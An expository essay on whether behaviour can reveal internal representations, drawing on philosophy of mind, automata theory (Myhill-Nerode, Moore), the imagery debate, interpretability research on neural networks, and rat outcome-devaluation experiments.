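# What behaviour can and cannot show about internal representation

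## Responding to a sign and using a structured representation

An animal or a machine that responds correctly to its surroundings may be reacting to a cue that usually goes with the right response. Or it may be using something like a map, a set of internal states arranged roughly as things outside are arranged. Psychologists who study animals, philosophers of mind and researchers who study artificial neural networks have all tried to tell the two cases apart, often from behaviour alone. How far behaviour can settle the question depends on exactly how the two cases differ.

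A dog that has heard a bell before every meal for some weeks salivates when the bell rings. This requires only a link from the sound to the saliva, though the dog may well have more (experiments on rats, described later, bear on this). A navigator who has never sailed between two particular ports can find both on a chart, lay a ruler from one to the other, read off a bearing and steer by it. This also requires the marks on the chart to stand to one another as the ports and headlands do, because the bearing comes from the relation between two marks. If the chart-maker put one port two miles too far west, the navigator's course to it would be wrong by a predictable amount, and so would every other course to that port, whereas a link from a sound to saliva cannot be wrong in this way.

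A *sign* is a cue that accompanies some state of affairs and triggers a response, without any internal copy of how that state of affairs relates to others. In *Learning and Representation*, the psychologist Gallistel (2008) similarly distinguishes two families of learning theories. In associative theories, which go back to Pavlov and Hull, experience rewires the brain so that behaviour suits the world better, without the brain computing a representation of the world. In representational theories, the brain computes such a representation and the animal acts on it.

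### What it is to match a structure

Suppose a family pencils its children's heights on a door frame. Rosa is 121 cm tall, Ivo 134 cm, and Mina a hair taller than Ivo. The pencil is blunt, so Ivo and Mina end up sharing a mark. The mapping from children to marks is a *homomorphism*: it carries relations in the first system onto relations in the second. Write *f* for the mapping, *R* for "at least as tall as" among the children and *S* for "at least as high as" among the marks. Then for any two children *a* and *b*,

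if *R*(*a*, *b*), then *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

A child with a higher mark on the frame is always taller than a child with a lower one. The frame loses some detail, though, because two children of different heights can share a mark.

An isomorphism is stricter because it pairs items one to one. Maley shows in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* why this requirement is too strict. A thermometer whose column moves only in whole centimetres from 0 to 100 has 101 heights to represent a continuous range of temperatures. No one-to-one pairing is possible, but the thermometer still works. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory, who had earlier used a version of isomorphism, concedes the point to Maley because nothing should prevent two items from sharing a counterpart.

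A homomorphism can preserve changes as well as relations. When the ship sails six miles north-east, the navigator moves the pencil point a matching distance across the chart. Moving the ship and then finding its place on the chart gives the same point as finding its place first and then moving the pencil.

The door frame does nothing unless somebody reads it. Gallistel therefore uses the term "functioning homomorphism" for cases in which the representing system uses the parallel to deal with the thing represented, as when an animal adds up its own movements and uses the sum to get home. A *structure-preserving representation* consists of a set of internal states whose relations match relations among things in the environment, and a system that uses the match.

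### Receptors, and whether they are any different

Philosophers draw a related contrast. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argued that much of what neuroscientists and builders of neural networks call representation is not representation. Anyone who calls an inner state a representation must explain how it functions as one in that particular system, which Ramsey calls the job-description challenge. Elements of an inner model meet this challenge because they stand in for parts of the thing modelled. A "receptor", an inner state that responds reliably to some stimulus and passes the effect along, does not, and Ramsey would rather call it a relay circuit or a causal mediator. A standard example is the infrared sensor in an automatic tap, which plays the same role as the handle on an ordinary tap, and nobody thinks the handle represents hands.

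Ramsey also imagines two mindless cars on an S-shaped road. In one, a rod turns the steering wheel the opposite way when it is pushed inwards. The other has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels to match. Ramsey counts the groove as a representation of the road and the rod as a mere receptor, though somebody standing by the road would see both cars take the same bend. The grooved car is the worse driver because it would still steer an S on a road of any other shape, which is a little awkward for anyone who associates inner models with intelligence.

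Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argued that the contrast between receptors and structural representations fails. Morgan takes Gallistel's account as the best statement of the structural view and breaks it into three conditions: the inner system is homomorphic with the outer one, causal influence from the outer system sustains the match, and the inner system guides behaviour towards the outer one. The metal strip in a thermostat, which Ramsey lists among the receptors, meets all three. It bends further as the room gets warmer, so "warmer than" maps to "more bent than"; the room's temperature causes the bending; and the bending switches the heating. The number of states does not separate the two kinds either. A car's oil light has two states and its fuel gauge has many, but Morgan sees no reason to deny that the oil light is also a measuring instrument, only a coarser one.

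Morgan then argues from the other direction, starting with the philosopher Fred Dretske's demanding version of the receptor idea. On this version, a state represents what it responds to only if evolution or learning recruited it to guide behaviour *because* it responds to that thing. Ramsey's counterexample is a person who plants a tree for its afternoon shade. The person exploits the way the shadow depends on the sun, but doesn't use the shadow to find out where the sun is. Morgan points out that the length of the shadow is also homomorphic to the height of the sun. If the example refutes Dretske's theory, it therefore refutes the theory of structural representations too, and any condition about the right kind of use that rescues one theory also rescues the other. The daily clocks inside living things satisfy both theories, and Gallistel and Dretske each claim them as examples, though plants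 have such clocks too. A Somali cavefish has a leftover clock that runs on a 47-hour period and doesn't track day and night, and this clock fails both. Morgan concludes: "Receptors just are structural representations." Morgan thinks people resist this because they picture structural representations as the mental models a person uses to remember or plan when the things concerned are absent, a further ability that neither theory requires.

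Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, suspects that the two sides mean different things by "using a structure". Some crickets hear the ultrasound of hunting bats. Artiga imagines a cell in the cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound and off when there is none. A structural match is easy to find. The cell fires fifty times faster when on than when off, the bat's call has a frequency 20,000 times higher than ordinary noise, and the first relation maps to the second. The cell helps the cricket escape, so in a weak sense of "use" the cricket uses this structure. But suppose an injection changed the ratio from fifty to a hundred, while "on" still went with bats and "off" with their absence. The cricket would escape exactly as well as before, so it uses the two states but not the relation between them.

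This gives Artiga a test, which earlier philosophers had proposed for other reasons: if a system uses an internal relation, it should do worse when that relation matches its external counterpart less well. The thermostat strip and many simple receptors probably fail. But plain associative learning passes, though most defenders of structural representation want to exclude it. A bee that has learned to look for nectar in yellow flowers has one inner state for the colour, another for the nectar and a connection between them. It feeds well because the connection matches a lasting link in the field. If a child paints the flowers pink and the bees learn pink instead, they will do badly once the paint has gone. By the same reasoning, a dog that salivates at a bell would pass if the bell called up an inner state for food, but not if the sound triggered salivation directly.

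Artiga tries stricter versions, adding one condition after another. Some further part of the system must respond to the relation itself. The system must perform varied operations on its states, as an insect does if it finds its way back to a feeding place by subtracting a stored view of the place from the present view. It must also be able to use the states while the thing represented is absent. These additions exclude the simple detectors, but Artiga doubts that the match of structure is then what makes the remaining cases representations. If a planning rat is a clear case of representation because it can think about absent places, then a match of structure, which the cricket's cell also has, explains rather little. The added features also don't always occur together in nature. A daily clock can run correctly for some days without light and still be a simple detector of time.

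Morgan and Artiga make it hard to believe in a sharp border between thermostats, which respond to signs, and charts, which are structured representations. However the dispute over the word "representation" is settled, experimenters can still test how many relations a system's inner states preserve and which of those relations its success depends on. The cricket's success depends on none of them, and it responds to ultrasound as a sign.

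### Why a bare match proves so little

The condition about use is needed because without it, almost anything matches almost anything. Maley illustrates this with the thermometer. Suppose heights are assigned to temperatures with no system at all, say 12 cm for 0 °C, 44 cm for 1 °C and 5 cm for 2 °C. Even this mapping preserves the order of the temperatures if one simply defines a relation among heights that holds from 12 to 44 and from 44 to 5.

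A structure-preserving assignment can be constructed from any set of things with a relation *R* to any other set with at least as many members. Each thing is assigned to a different member of the second set, in any way, and a relation *S* is defined to hold between two members exactly when *R* holds between the things assigned to them. The assignment preserves structure because *S* was defined to ensure that it does, so the only real constraint is that the second set be large enough. Morgan gives the example of a map of the New York subway. The map's pattern of connections may also fit some population of neurons in the reader's head, but that doesn't make it a map of those neurons.

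Most accounts therefore add requirements. Two common ones are that the mapping should be simple and that the system should use the match. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, splits the second requirement into two questions. The first is whether later processing responds to the internal relation at all. Slight differences in neurons' colour might happen to line up with something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. The second is whether success depends on the match with this particular thing outside the system. Relations in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain constantly uses those relations, the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies.

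Even if a match between a model's internal responses and the world is not accidental, the model may not be using it. Williams discusses a finding that language models, which are networks trained on text, tend to have more similar internal responses to words for more similar colours. The match is modest but statistically significant. However, the patterns in which people use colour words also mirror the similarities between colours. A model could therefore be using a match with the text, with the match to the colours as a by-product.

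### Looking inside a network

An artificial neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers, over many examples, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, layer by layer, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple function, often a weighted sum, that a researcher fits to read some fact about the environment from the activations. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see whether behaviour changes as it should if the state has its supposed content. One well-known network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and its makers found a single unit whose activation tracked how favourable the review was. The network wrote unfavourable text when they held the unit at zero and favourable text when they held it at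 one.

That experiment changed one state. Showing that a network uses a *relation* requires intervening on the relation, and Williams describes an experiment that comes closer to this. Researchers extracted from a language model the step that takes its activations from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added the same step when the model was processing other countries. This moved the model from China to Beijing and from Somalia to Mogadishu. The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the model does not rely on this one step in every case.

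In machine learning, people usually call an internal structure-preserving representation of an environment a *world model*, but they use the term loosely. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to define it precisely. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is a real living room. A camera, α, turns the room into an input *X*. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into activations *Z*, and the second part, *f*₂, turns these into motor commands *Y*. The simplified world *M* is the robot's position on a floor plan. A function φ maps the real room to the floor plan, and another, *g*, maps the activations to the floor plan.

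```
 input X  ---- f₁ ---->  activations Z  ---- f₂ ---->  output Y
    ^                          |
    |  α                       |  g  (simple)
    |                          v
 world W  ---- φ ---->  simplified world M
```

The activations contain a world model if the two routes from *W* to *M* agree: φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every state *w* of the room, or near enough in practice. This means that a simple reading of the activations gives the same position on the plan as looking at the room would.

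Both *g* and φ must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. Otherwise one could pick any *g*, call its output *M*, define φ as the whole route through the network, and claim to have found a world model. *g* is usually linear, which also gives the definition much of its structural content, because a pattern of activations halfway between two others must then map to the point halfway between their points on the plan. The limit on φ is vaguer. Nobody can write down a living room as a mathematical object, so Li and colleagues require only that a person could describe the function in reasonable terms.

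The definition concerns what is inside the network, so predicting every tic-tac-toe board correctly from a stored table of moves does not by itself give a program a model of the game. The definition is deliberately weak. It covers only the *state*, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, and not how actions change the state. It also does not require the network to use *M* for anything, which by Gallistel's standard is half of what a representation is. Li and colleagues add that requirement separately, as a condition they call "causal", along with others that rule out cases where the model was already in the input.

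The word "simple" matters even when a researcher uses interventions to look for the evidence of use that a bare match lacks. In the method that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the researcher starts with an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds one variable with the value it would have had for a different input, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. One assumption is that the activations keep different inputs distinct. The activations then hold all the information about the input, and a complicated enough map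 can do the computation that the network was supposed to do.

Sutter and colleagues tested unrestricted maps on language models with random weights instead of trained ones. The task was to complete a sentence by naming the person who receives something, which an untrained model cannot do. Their maps still reached 100 per cent agreement with an algorithm for the task. So interventions do not make up for an unrestricted map, and simplicity and use are both needed. No one knows exactly how simple the map must be. There is good evidence that networks store some information in ways no linear function can read, but without the linear limit, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests that the degree of simplicity is informative.

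### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about what lies behind a response rest on three kinds of evidence. *Observed behaviour* is the finite set of responses recorded in the situations tested. *Complete behaviour* is all the responses a system would give to every possible sequence of inputs. No one ever has this, because there are too many sequences to test. With ten possible inputs at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps alone, most of which will never come up in any experiment. *Internal evidence* comes from within the system, including its anatomy, recordings of neurons or activations, and the results of probes and interventions.

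Ramsey's two cars have the same observed behaviour if they have been watched only on the S-shaped road. Their complete behaviour differs, because the grooved car would run into the verge on a straight road. Looking under the bodywork would also tell them apart. Trying more roads works for this pair only because the cars behave differently on some road, and some pairs of machines that differ inside behave the same on every road.

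## Different machines that give the same responses

A walker starts in the middle of a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and steps one position left or right at a time without leaving the line. A machine receives only the moves. After each move, it has to report which moves are legal next: only right at position 1, only left at position 5, and both at positions 2 to 4.

Machine A keeps a count that starts at 3, goes up by one for every step right and goes down by one for every step left. It outputs "right" when the count is 1, "left" when it is 5 and "both" otherwise.

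Machine B has a printed table with a row for every history, meaning every legal sequence of moves from the start. It stores the moves made so far, finds the matching row and reports the answer printed there. After left, right, right, for example, the walker is at position 4, and the answer in that row is "both". Whoever printed the table worked out every answer correctly, so the two machines give the same report after any history in the table.

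A needs five numbers however long the walk is, but B needs a table that grows exponentially with the number of moves. There are two histories of one move, four of two moves, six of three and twelve of four. After an odd number of moves the walker is always at 2 or 4, and from either place there are three legal ways to make the next two moves (from 2, they are left-right, right-left and right-right). The number of histories therefore triples with every two additional moves, and a table for all histories of up to 2*k* moves has 3ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 rows. That is 727 rows for ten moves, 177,145 for twenty, more than ten billion for forty and about 2 × 10²⁴ for a hundred. If there is no limit on the length of the walk, the table is infinite.

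### Which histories a machine must keep apart

Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same next move, so no single report can tell them apart. Sequences of two moves can:

| Position | left | right | left-left | right-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | legal | illegal | legal |
| 2 | legal | legal | illegal | legal |
| 3 | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| 4 | legal | legal | legal | illegal |
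| 5 | legal | illegal | legal | illegal |

Two steps left would take a walker at 2 off the line, and two steps right would do the same to a walker at 4. From 3, both sequences are legal. Every row of the table is different, so these four tests distinguish all five positions.

A machine that keeps track of nothing can also score well on one-step answers. On a line of a thousand positions, a machine that ignores the moves and always reports that both moves are possible is right at 998 of them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, therefore bases its measures for trained networks on longer continuations.

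The general result is the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Let *U* be the set of all legal sequences of moves. Two histories *x* and *y* are equivalent if no continuation separates them, so that for every sequence *z*,

*xz* is in *U* exactly when *yz* is in *U*.

This sorts all histories into classes. In the version that Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* credits to Nerode, a machine with finitely many states can recognise *U* if and only if there are finitely many classes, and the smallest number of states it can have is the number of classes. If two histories leave a machine in the same state, the machine must treat every continuation of them alike, so it needs at least one state per class. One per class is also enough, because the classes can serve as the states, with the move *a* leading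 from the class of *x* to the class of *xa*.

The walker's legal histories fall into five classes, one for each position. A sixth class holds every sequence that breaks the rules. Other tasks have infinitely many classes. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of sequences with some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s. To recognise these sequences, a machine has to store the number of 0s before the 1, and no finite set of states is enough for every number.

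Complete behaviour therefore determines which histories a system must distinguish. Any machine that always answers correctly has to distinguish a history that ends at 2 from one that ends at 3, even though its next report is the same for both. Correct behaviour thus guarantees a homomorphism, which is a mapping from the machine's states onto the five positions in which each move between states corresponds to the same move between positions.

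But B has it too. Each row of its table belongs to one position, and adding "right" to a history takes B from a row for position 3 to a row for position 4. B distinguishes far more histories than it needs to, which the theorem allows. Nothing in B uses the fact that thousands of rows belong to the same position, and finding a row's position requires counting its lefts and rights, as A does. An error would reveal the difference, because a misprint in B's table spoils the answer after one history, whereas a mistake in A's rule for the number 5 spoils the answer after every history that ends there.

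The theorem doesn't determine the format of the states either. A could keep its count as a numeral, as the height of a column of water, or as one of five arbitrary words, with a list that gives the next word for each word and move. The water heights are in the same order as the positions, while the words are ordered only by the list. All three versions have the same complete behaviour.

### What a finite experiment leaves open

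Nobody observes all of a machine's behaviour. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore considered an experimenter who can feed inputs into a sealed box and watch the outputs. He proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is another machine that would have given the same results, though some further experiment would tell the two apart. A copy of A that works properly for a thousand moves and then always reports "both" passes every test of up to a thousand moves. There are also machines that no experiment can tell apart, such as A and a version of A with spare states that duplicate others.

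It is much easier to find out whether two machines differ if the experimenter knows how many states they can have. Rabin and Scott proved that if two machines with *m* and *n* states differ, they differ on some sequence shorter than *m* × *n*. A tighter bound on the length of that sequence is *m* + *n* − 2. For two machines with six states each, the bound is ten moves. There are only 2,047 sequences of left and right with at most ten moves, so the experimenter could try them all in an afternoon. Nobody has a useful bound of this kind for an animal or a large network.

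### Images and propositions

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about what underlies mental images. Some thought that a person who imagines a scene has an internal state laid out in space, rather like a picture. Others thought that people store both images and sentences as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between the two views.

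Anderson divides any theory of this kind into three processes. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus into an internal state. Transformation, *T*, turns one internal state into another, and decoding, *D*, turns an internal state into a response. Now suppose that a function *f* translates every picture into a different set of propositions, and that *f*⁻¹ translates back. A rival theory can then use these processes, read from right to left:

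```
E* = f E        T* = f T f⁻¹        D* = D f⁻¹
```

For any stimulus *S*, the rival's response is

```
D* T* E*(S) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D T E(S)
```

because each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* next to it. The rival gives the same response, and it also goes through a matching internal state at every step. Anderson concludes that it can reproduce reaction times as well, provided that each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original.

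Anderson uses an example to answer the objection that it would be absurd for a mind to keep translating propositions into pictures and back. In the experiment he discusses, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares, and the mind turns the grid a little at a time until the letter is upright. In the rival theory, the letter R is a list of statements about six line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the tilt of the whole letter. Here *T*\* only has to change the number for the tilt in small steps, which requires no translation. Anderson considers changing a number slowly no more arbitrary than turning a picture slowly.

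The argument works only if the translation keeps every distinction that the original theory makes. Anderson thinks this condition holds for pictures and propositions, since everything in a picture can be put into propositions. Anderson doesn't conclude that psychology is hopeless, because data can still rule out a model, along with every model that mimics it.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support these conclusions. One of the five fallacies Hayes-Roth alleges is the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This objection has some force for the theories psychologists actually propose. If a theory holds that people store which strokes of a letter meet but not how long they are, the picture can't be reconstructed from its propositions, and an experiment on the lengths of strokes could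 refute the theory. But the objection doesn't show that behaviour reveals format in general. A and B give the same reports even though no invertible function connects their states, because many of B's histories correspond to one of A's numbers.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading advocate of propositions, also rejected Anderson's conclusion. He argued that a theory of the mind should match the steps by which the mind reaches its answers, and that there is evidence about those steps. In his view, the possibility of a rival hypothesis that nobody has formulated is no more worrying in psychology than in physics. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn took the main evidence to be "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how much more work some inputs require than others. For instance, if B searches its table from the top, it will slow down as the walk gets longer, while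 A will not.

Anderson could reply that a faster search would hide the difference. The dispute then depends on whether a theorist may freely choose the speed of each step. Anderson accepts some limits on this choice, and calls it "outrageously inefficient" for a mind to hold back a fast process just to imitate a slower one. Anderson therefore thinks that experiments might show whether people have one internal code or several, but not what those codes are like. Decisive evidence about that would have to come from physiology, and Anderson thinks it is unlikely to appear.

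### A table that holds a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) used a machine like B to argue that intelligence is not a matter of behaviour alone. The machine holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length, and at each turn the machine finds one that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It seems intelligent to the person at the other keyboard. Block thought the machine clearly had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

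The common objection that no such table could exist does not refute Block, because his argument is about what intelligence is and requires only a machine that is possible in principle. The objection is based on the table's size. Even if good sense left only two choices for each character on average, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, conversations of a thousand characters, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

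The reply is still useful to an experimenter. If a machine with room for a thousand rows answers correctly on every walk of up to forty moves, it cannot be B, whose table would need ten billion rows. It must treat many histories as the same, and except near the end of the walk it can only merge histories that lead to the same position. Behaviour and a limit on size can therefore together rule out the full table. Theorems that infer a representation from behaviour, discussed later in connection with ants, also rely on added premises. But a limit on size does not settle the format, because translating one set of states into another of the same size takes no extra room.

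### The same freedom in a neural network

The simplest network with a hidden layer between input and output has two grids of weights and only multiplies and adds. The first grid, *W*₁, turns the input, a list of numbers *x*, into the hidden layer, a list of activations *h* = *W*₁*x*. The second grid, the readout *W*₂, turns *h* into the output, *y* = *W*₂*h*.

Now take any invertible grid of numbers *G*, which can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden layer as long as some other grid, *G*⁻¹, undoes the change. Replace *W*₁ with *GW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*G*⁻¹. The output becomes

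*W*₂*G*⁻¹*GW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

which is what it was before. This holds for every possible input, so the two networks have the same complete behaviour. The trick is Anderson's, with *G* in the place of *f*.

Suppose a hidden layer of two units has the activations (1, 1) for input P, (4, 1) for Q and (1, 5) for R, and the readout adds the two activations. The outputs are 2, 5 and 6, and P is closer to Q (distance 3) than to R (distance 4). Now let *G* multiply the first activation by 4 and halve the second. The activations become (4, 0.5), (16, 0.5) and (4, 2.5), and the new readout adds a quarter of the first to twice the second. The outputs are still 2, 5 and 6, but P is now closer to R (distance 2) than to Q (distance 12). Anyone who took distance in the hidden layer as a sign of what the network treats as similar would conclude that P is more similar to Q in the first network and to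 R in the second.

When *g* is linear, a linear probe can read the same facts from both networks. If a probe with weights *c* reads a fact from the old activations as *ch*, a probe with weights *cG*⁻¹ reads the same fact from the new ones. The researcher has to refit the probe, since the old weights will generally give wrong readings. A point halfway between two others also stays halfway between them. So by the definition Li and colleagues proposed, either both networks have a world model or neither does.

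Researchers disagree about whether two such hidden layers should count as the same. One argument for ignoring the difference, reported in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), is that a linear layer immediately afterwards could undo it. Critics answer that such changes affect training, and that ignoring them makes almost all representations equivalent when a layer has more units than there are inputs to compare.

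Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compare representations by information instead of distance. They count two representations as similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does, and as functionally similar if each contains all the information relevant to a given task that the other does. They prove that the first kind of similarity implies the second but not the reverse, because two systems can discard different irrelevant details. By this standard, the stretched network has the same representation as the original. A and B have different representations, because B's stored history records the walker's whole route and A's count records only where the route ended.

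### How far the hidden layer can vary

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every setting of the weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. These solutions can vary even more than *G* allows, because the hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout cancels it. In one example, the network learned where items belong in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that made the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly, but the similarities among its activations did not reflect the hierarchy.

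They also let the weights move at random among settings that solve the task. The output stayed the same while the hidden layer's activity drifted, and a linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed. Neuroscientists have recorded similar drift in animals whose behaviour is stable. The result suggests that such drift can occur without any change in what the brain computes.

Most practical networks are not linear, usually because they apply a simple non-linear step to each unit, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. An arbitrary *G* would then change the output. One can still reorder the units, multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, or add units that feed into nothing, all without changing the output. Braun and colleagues trained a non-linear network of this kind to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its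 activations for 1,024 images until they looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. This is a weaker match than in the linear case, because it covers only the network's choice of digit, and only on the training images. However, changes that preserved the output exactly could also hide the structure of the task.

Brains and trained networks often have hidden states that reflect the structure of their tasks, which is puzzling if almost any hidden layer could produce the same responses. Braun and colleagues tested several explanations. In their linear networks, good performance on new data does not require such states. Resistance to input noise does not require them either, because the noise passes through the same overall function whatever the hidden layer looks like.

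Noise in the weights is different, because an error in a readout weight does more damage when the activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an input weight does more damage when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with the sum of the squares of all the activations and all the readout weights. In the example with P, Q and R, this sum is 47 for the original network and about 299 for the stretched one. Stretching a unit's activations shrinks its readout weights, and the sum is smallest when the two are in balance. Rotating the hidden layer changes neither the sum nor any of the distances. The networks that best withstand noise in their weights therefore all have the same pattern of similarities in the hidden layer, which is determined by the task.

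We can therefore infer something about internal geometry from behaviour, provided there is separate evidence that the system had to tolerate this kind of noise. That is often plausible, because synapses are noisy and training methods that favour small weights have a similar effect. The proof covers only two-layer linear networks, but in experiments with the digit networks, adding noise to the weights made versions with rescaled or superfluous units get worse faster than the originals.

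### Two ways to add and two ways to draw

Networks can also reach the same answers by different algorithms. An early demonstration, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), studied small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 11 makes 8. The networks used a 59-hour clock, which gives only 3,481 pairs of numbers, few enough to check every answer.

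Some networks used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the clock, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the two angles. Others used a method the researchers call the pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 8 on that clock, so the line through 4 and 10 represents the answer 8. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The networks solved this by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each.

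Both kinds of network can get every sum right, but the scores from which they pick their answers differ. In a pizza network, the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. An experimenter who recorded the scores, and not only the answers, would therefore have a clue to the difference without examining the network's internals. Fairly small changes to the design, such as the width of the layers, could change which method a network learned.

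In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. For each of these, Kumar and colleagues trained another network by the usual method to reproduce the picture.

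The two networks drew practically the same picture of a skull, but changing single weights had very different effects. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another closed an eye, while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because it mixes features that ought to vary separately. They suspect that large networks have the same fault and that it hampers further learning, though a handful of small networks that each draw one picture can't establish that.

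## A rat pressing a lever: does it represent the food?

Two rats can press a lever equally often for different reasons. One may press because the sight of the lever triggers the movement, and the other because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it. An experimenter cannot tell which is which by watching them press. A *transfer test* may distinguish them by putting the rats in a situation they did not meet in training, where rival accounts of what they have learned predict different responses.

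Psychologists distinguish two kinds of training with rewards and punishments. In *Pavlovian* (or classical) *conditioning*, one event signals another regardless of what the animal does. Pavlov's dogs got meat powder after the bell whether they salivated or not. In *instrumental* (or operant) *conditioning*, the outcome depends on what the animal does. A hungry rat gets a food pellet only if it presses the lever.

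### Two accounts of a trained response

According to the stimulus-response account, each pellet strengthens a link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing. The pellet has no other role, since nothing in the link refers to food. On this account, the lever is a sign in the sense defined earlier. According to the other account, the rat links pressing to an internal state that represents the food, and it presses because it currently wants that food.

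Both accounts predict the same behaviour during training. Pressing increases as pellets arrive, because each pellet strengthens whichever link the rat has. If the pellets stop, that link weakens, so pressing gradually dies away.

The difference between the accounts is partly one of degree. A rat's brain processes a pellet in stages, from smell and taste to the movements of chewing. A learned link might lead to an early stage, something like a perception of food, or to a late one, a movement. Experimenters can still ask whether the link passes through anything that changes when the rat comes to value the food less.

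### Making the food worse

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard test, called *outcome devaluation* or *reinforcer devaluation*. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever for a food. With the lever removed, they then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by giving them lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they eat it. They then return the lever and count the presses without giving any food.

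The lever has to be absent while the food is made unattractive. If a rat pressed, ate and then fell ill, the illness could directly weaken the link between lever and pressing, and a rat with only that link would then press less. The food has to be absent from the test because a rat that didn't know what pressing produces would otherwise press, receive food it now dislikes, and learn to press less. When no food arrives, a rat can press less from the outset only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

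A control group is also necessary, because nausea might make rats generally sluggish or wary. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two foods. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the control group to the free one. In the test without food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

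Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the rats received the two foods on separate days. In the second, the foods alternated strictly within each session, so the rats got both in the same box on the same day, and only one of them depended on pressing. Both versions gave the same result. The control group might have pressed more only because its aversion was weaker, so Adams and Dickinson also tested how well each food could get the rats pressing again. The two aversions were comparable in strength.

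A link between the lever and pressing cannot by itself explain this result. Both groups had learned to press for the same food, and both had learned to dislike a food. They differed in whether the food they disliked was the one that pressing produced. This difference could affect their pressing only if what they had learned about pressing included the food.

Rats can learn which particular reward a response earns. In other experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses, each of which earned a drink with one of two flavours. Making one flavour aversive reduced the responses that had produced it, and making a flavour more attractive by pairing it with sugar increased them. If the rats had linked the responses only to "something good", they would not have known which ones to change.

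Researchers still use the test. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a version in which mice press for a flavoured liquid food. Each mouse drinks its fill of the flavour it earned in training before one test, and of a different flavour before another. Each mouse therefore serves as its own control, and a general loss of appetite affects both tests. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they were full of the flavour they had earned than when they were full of the other.

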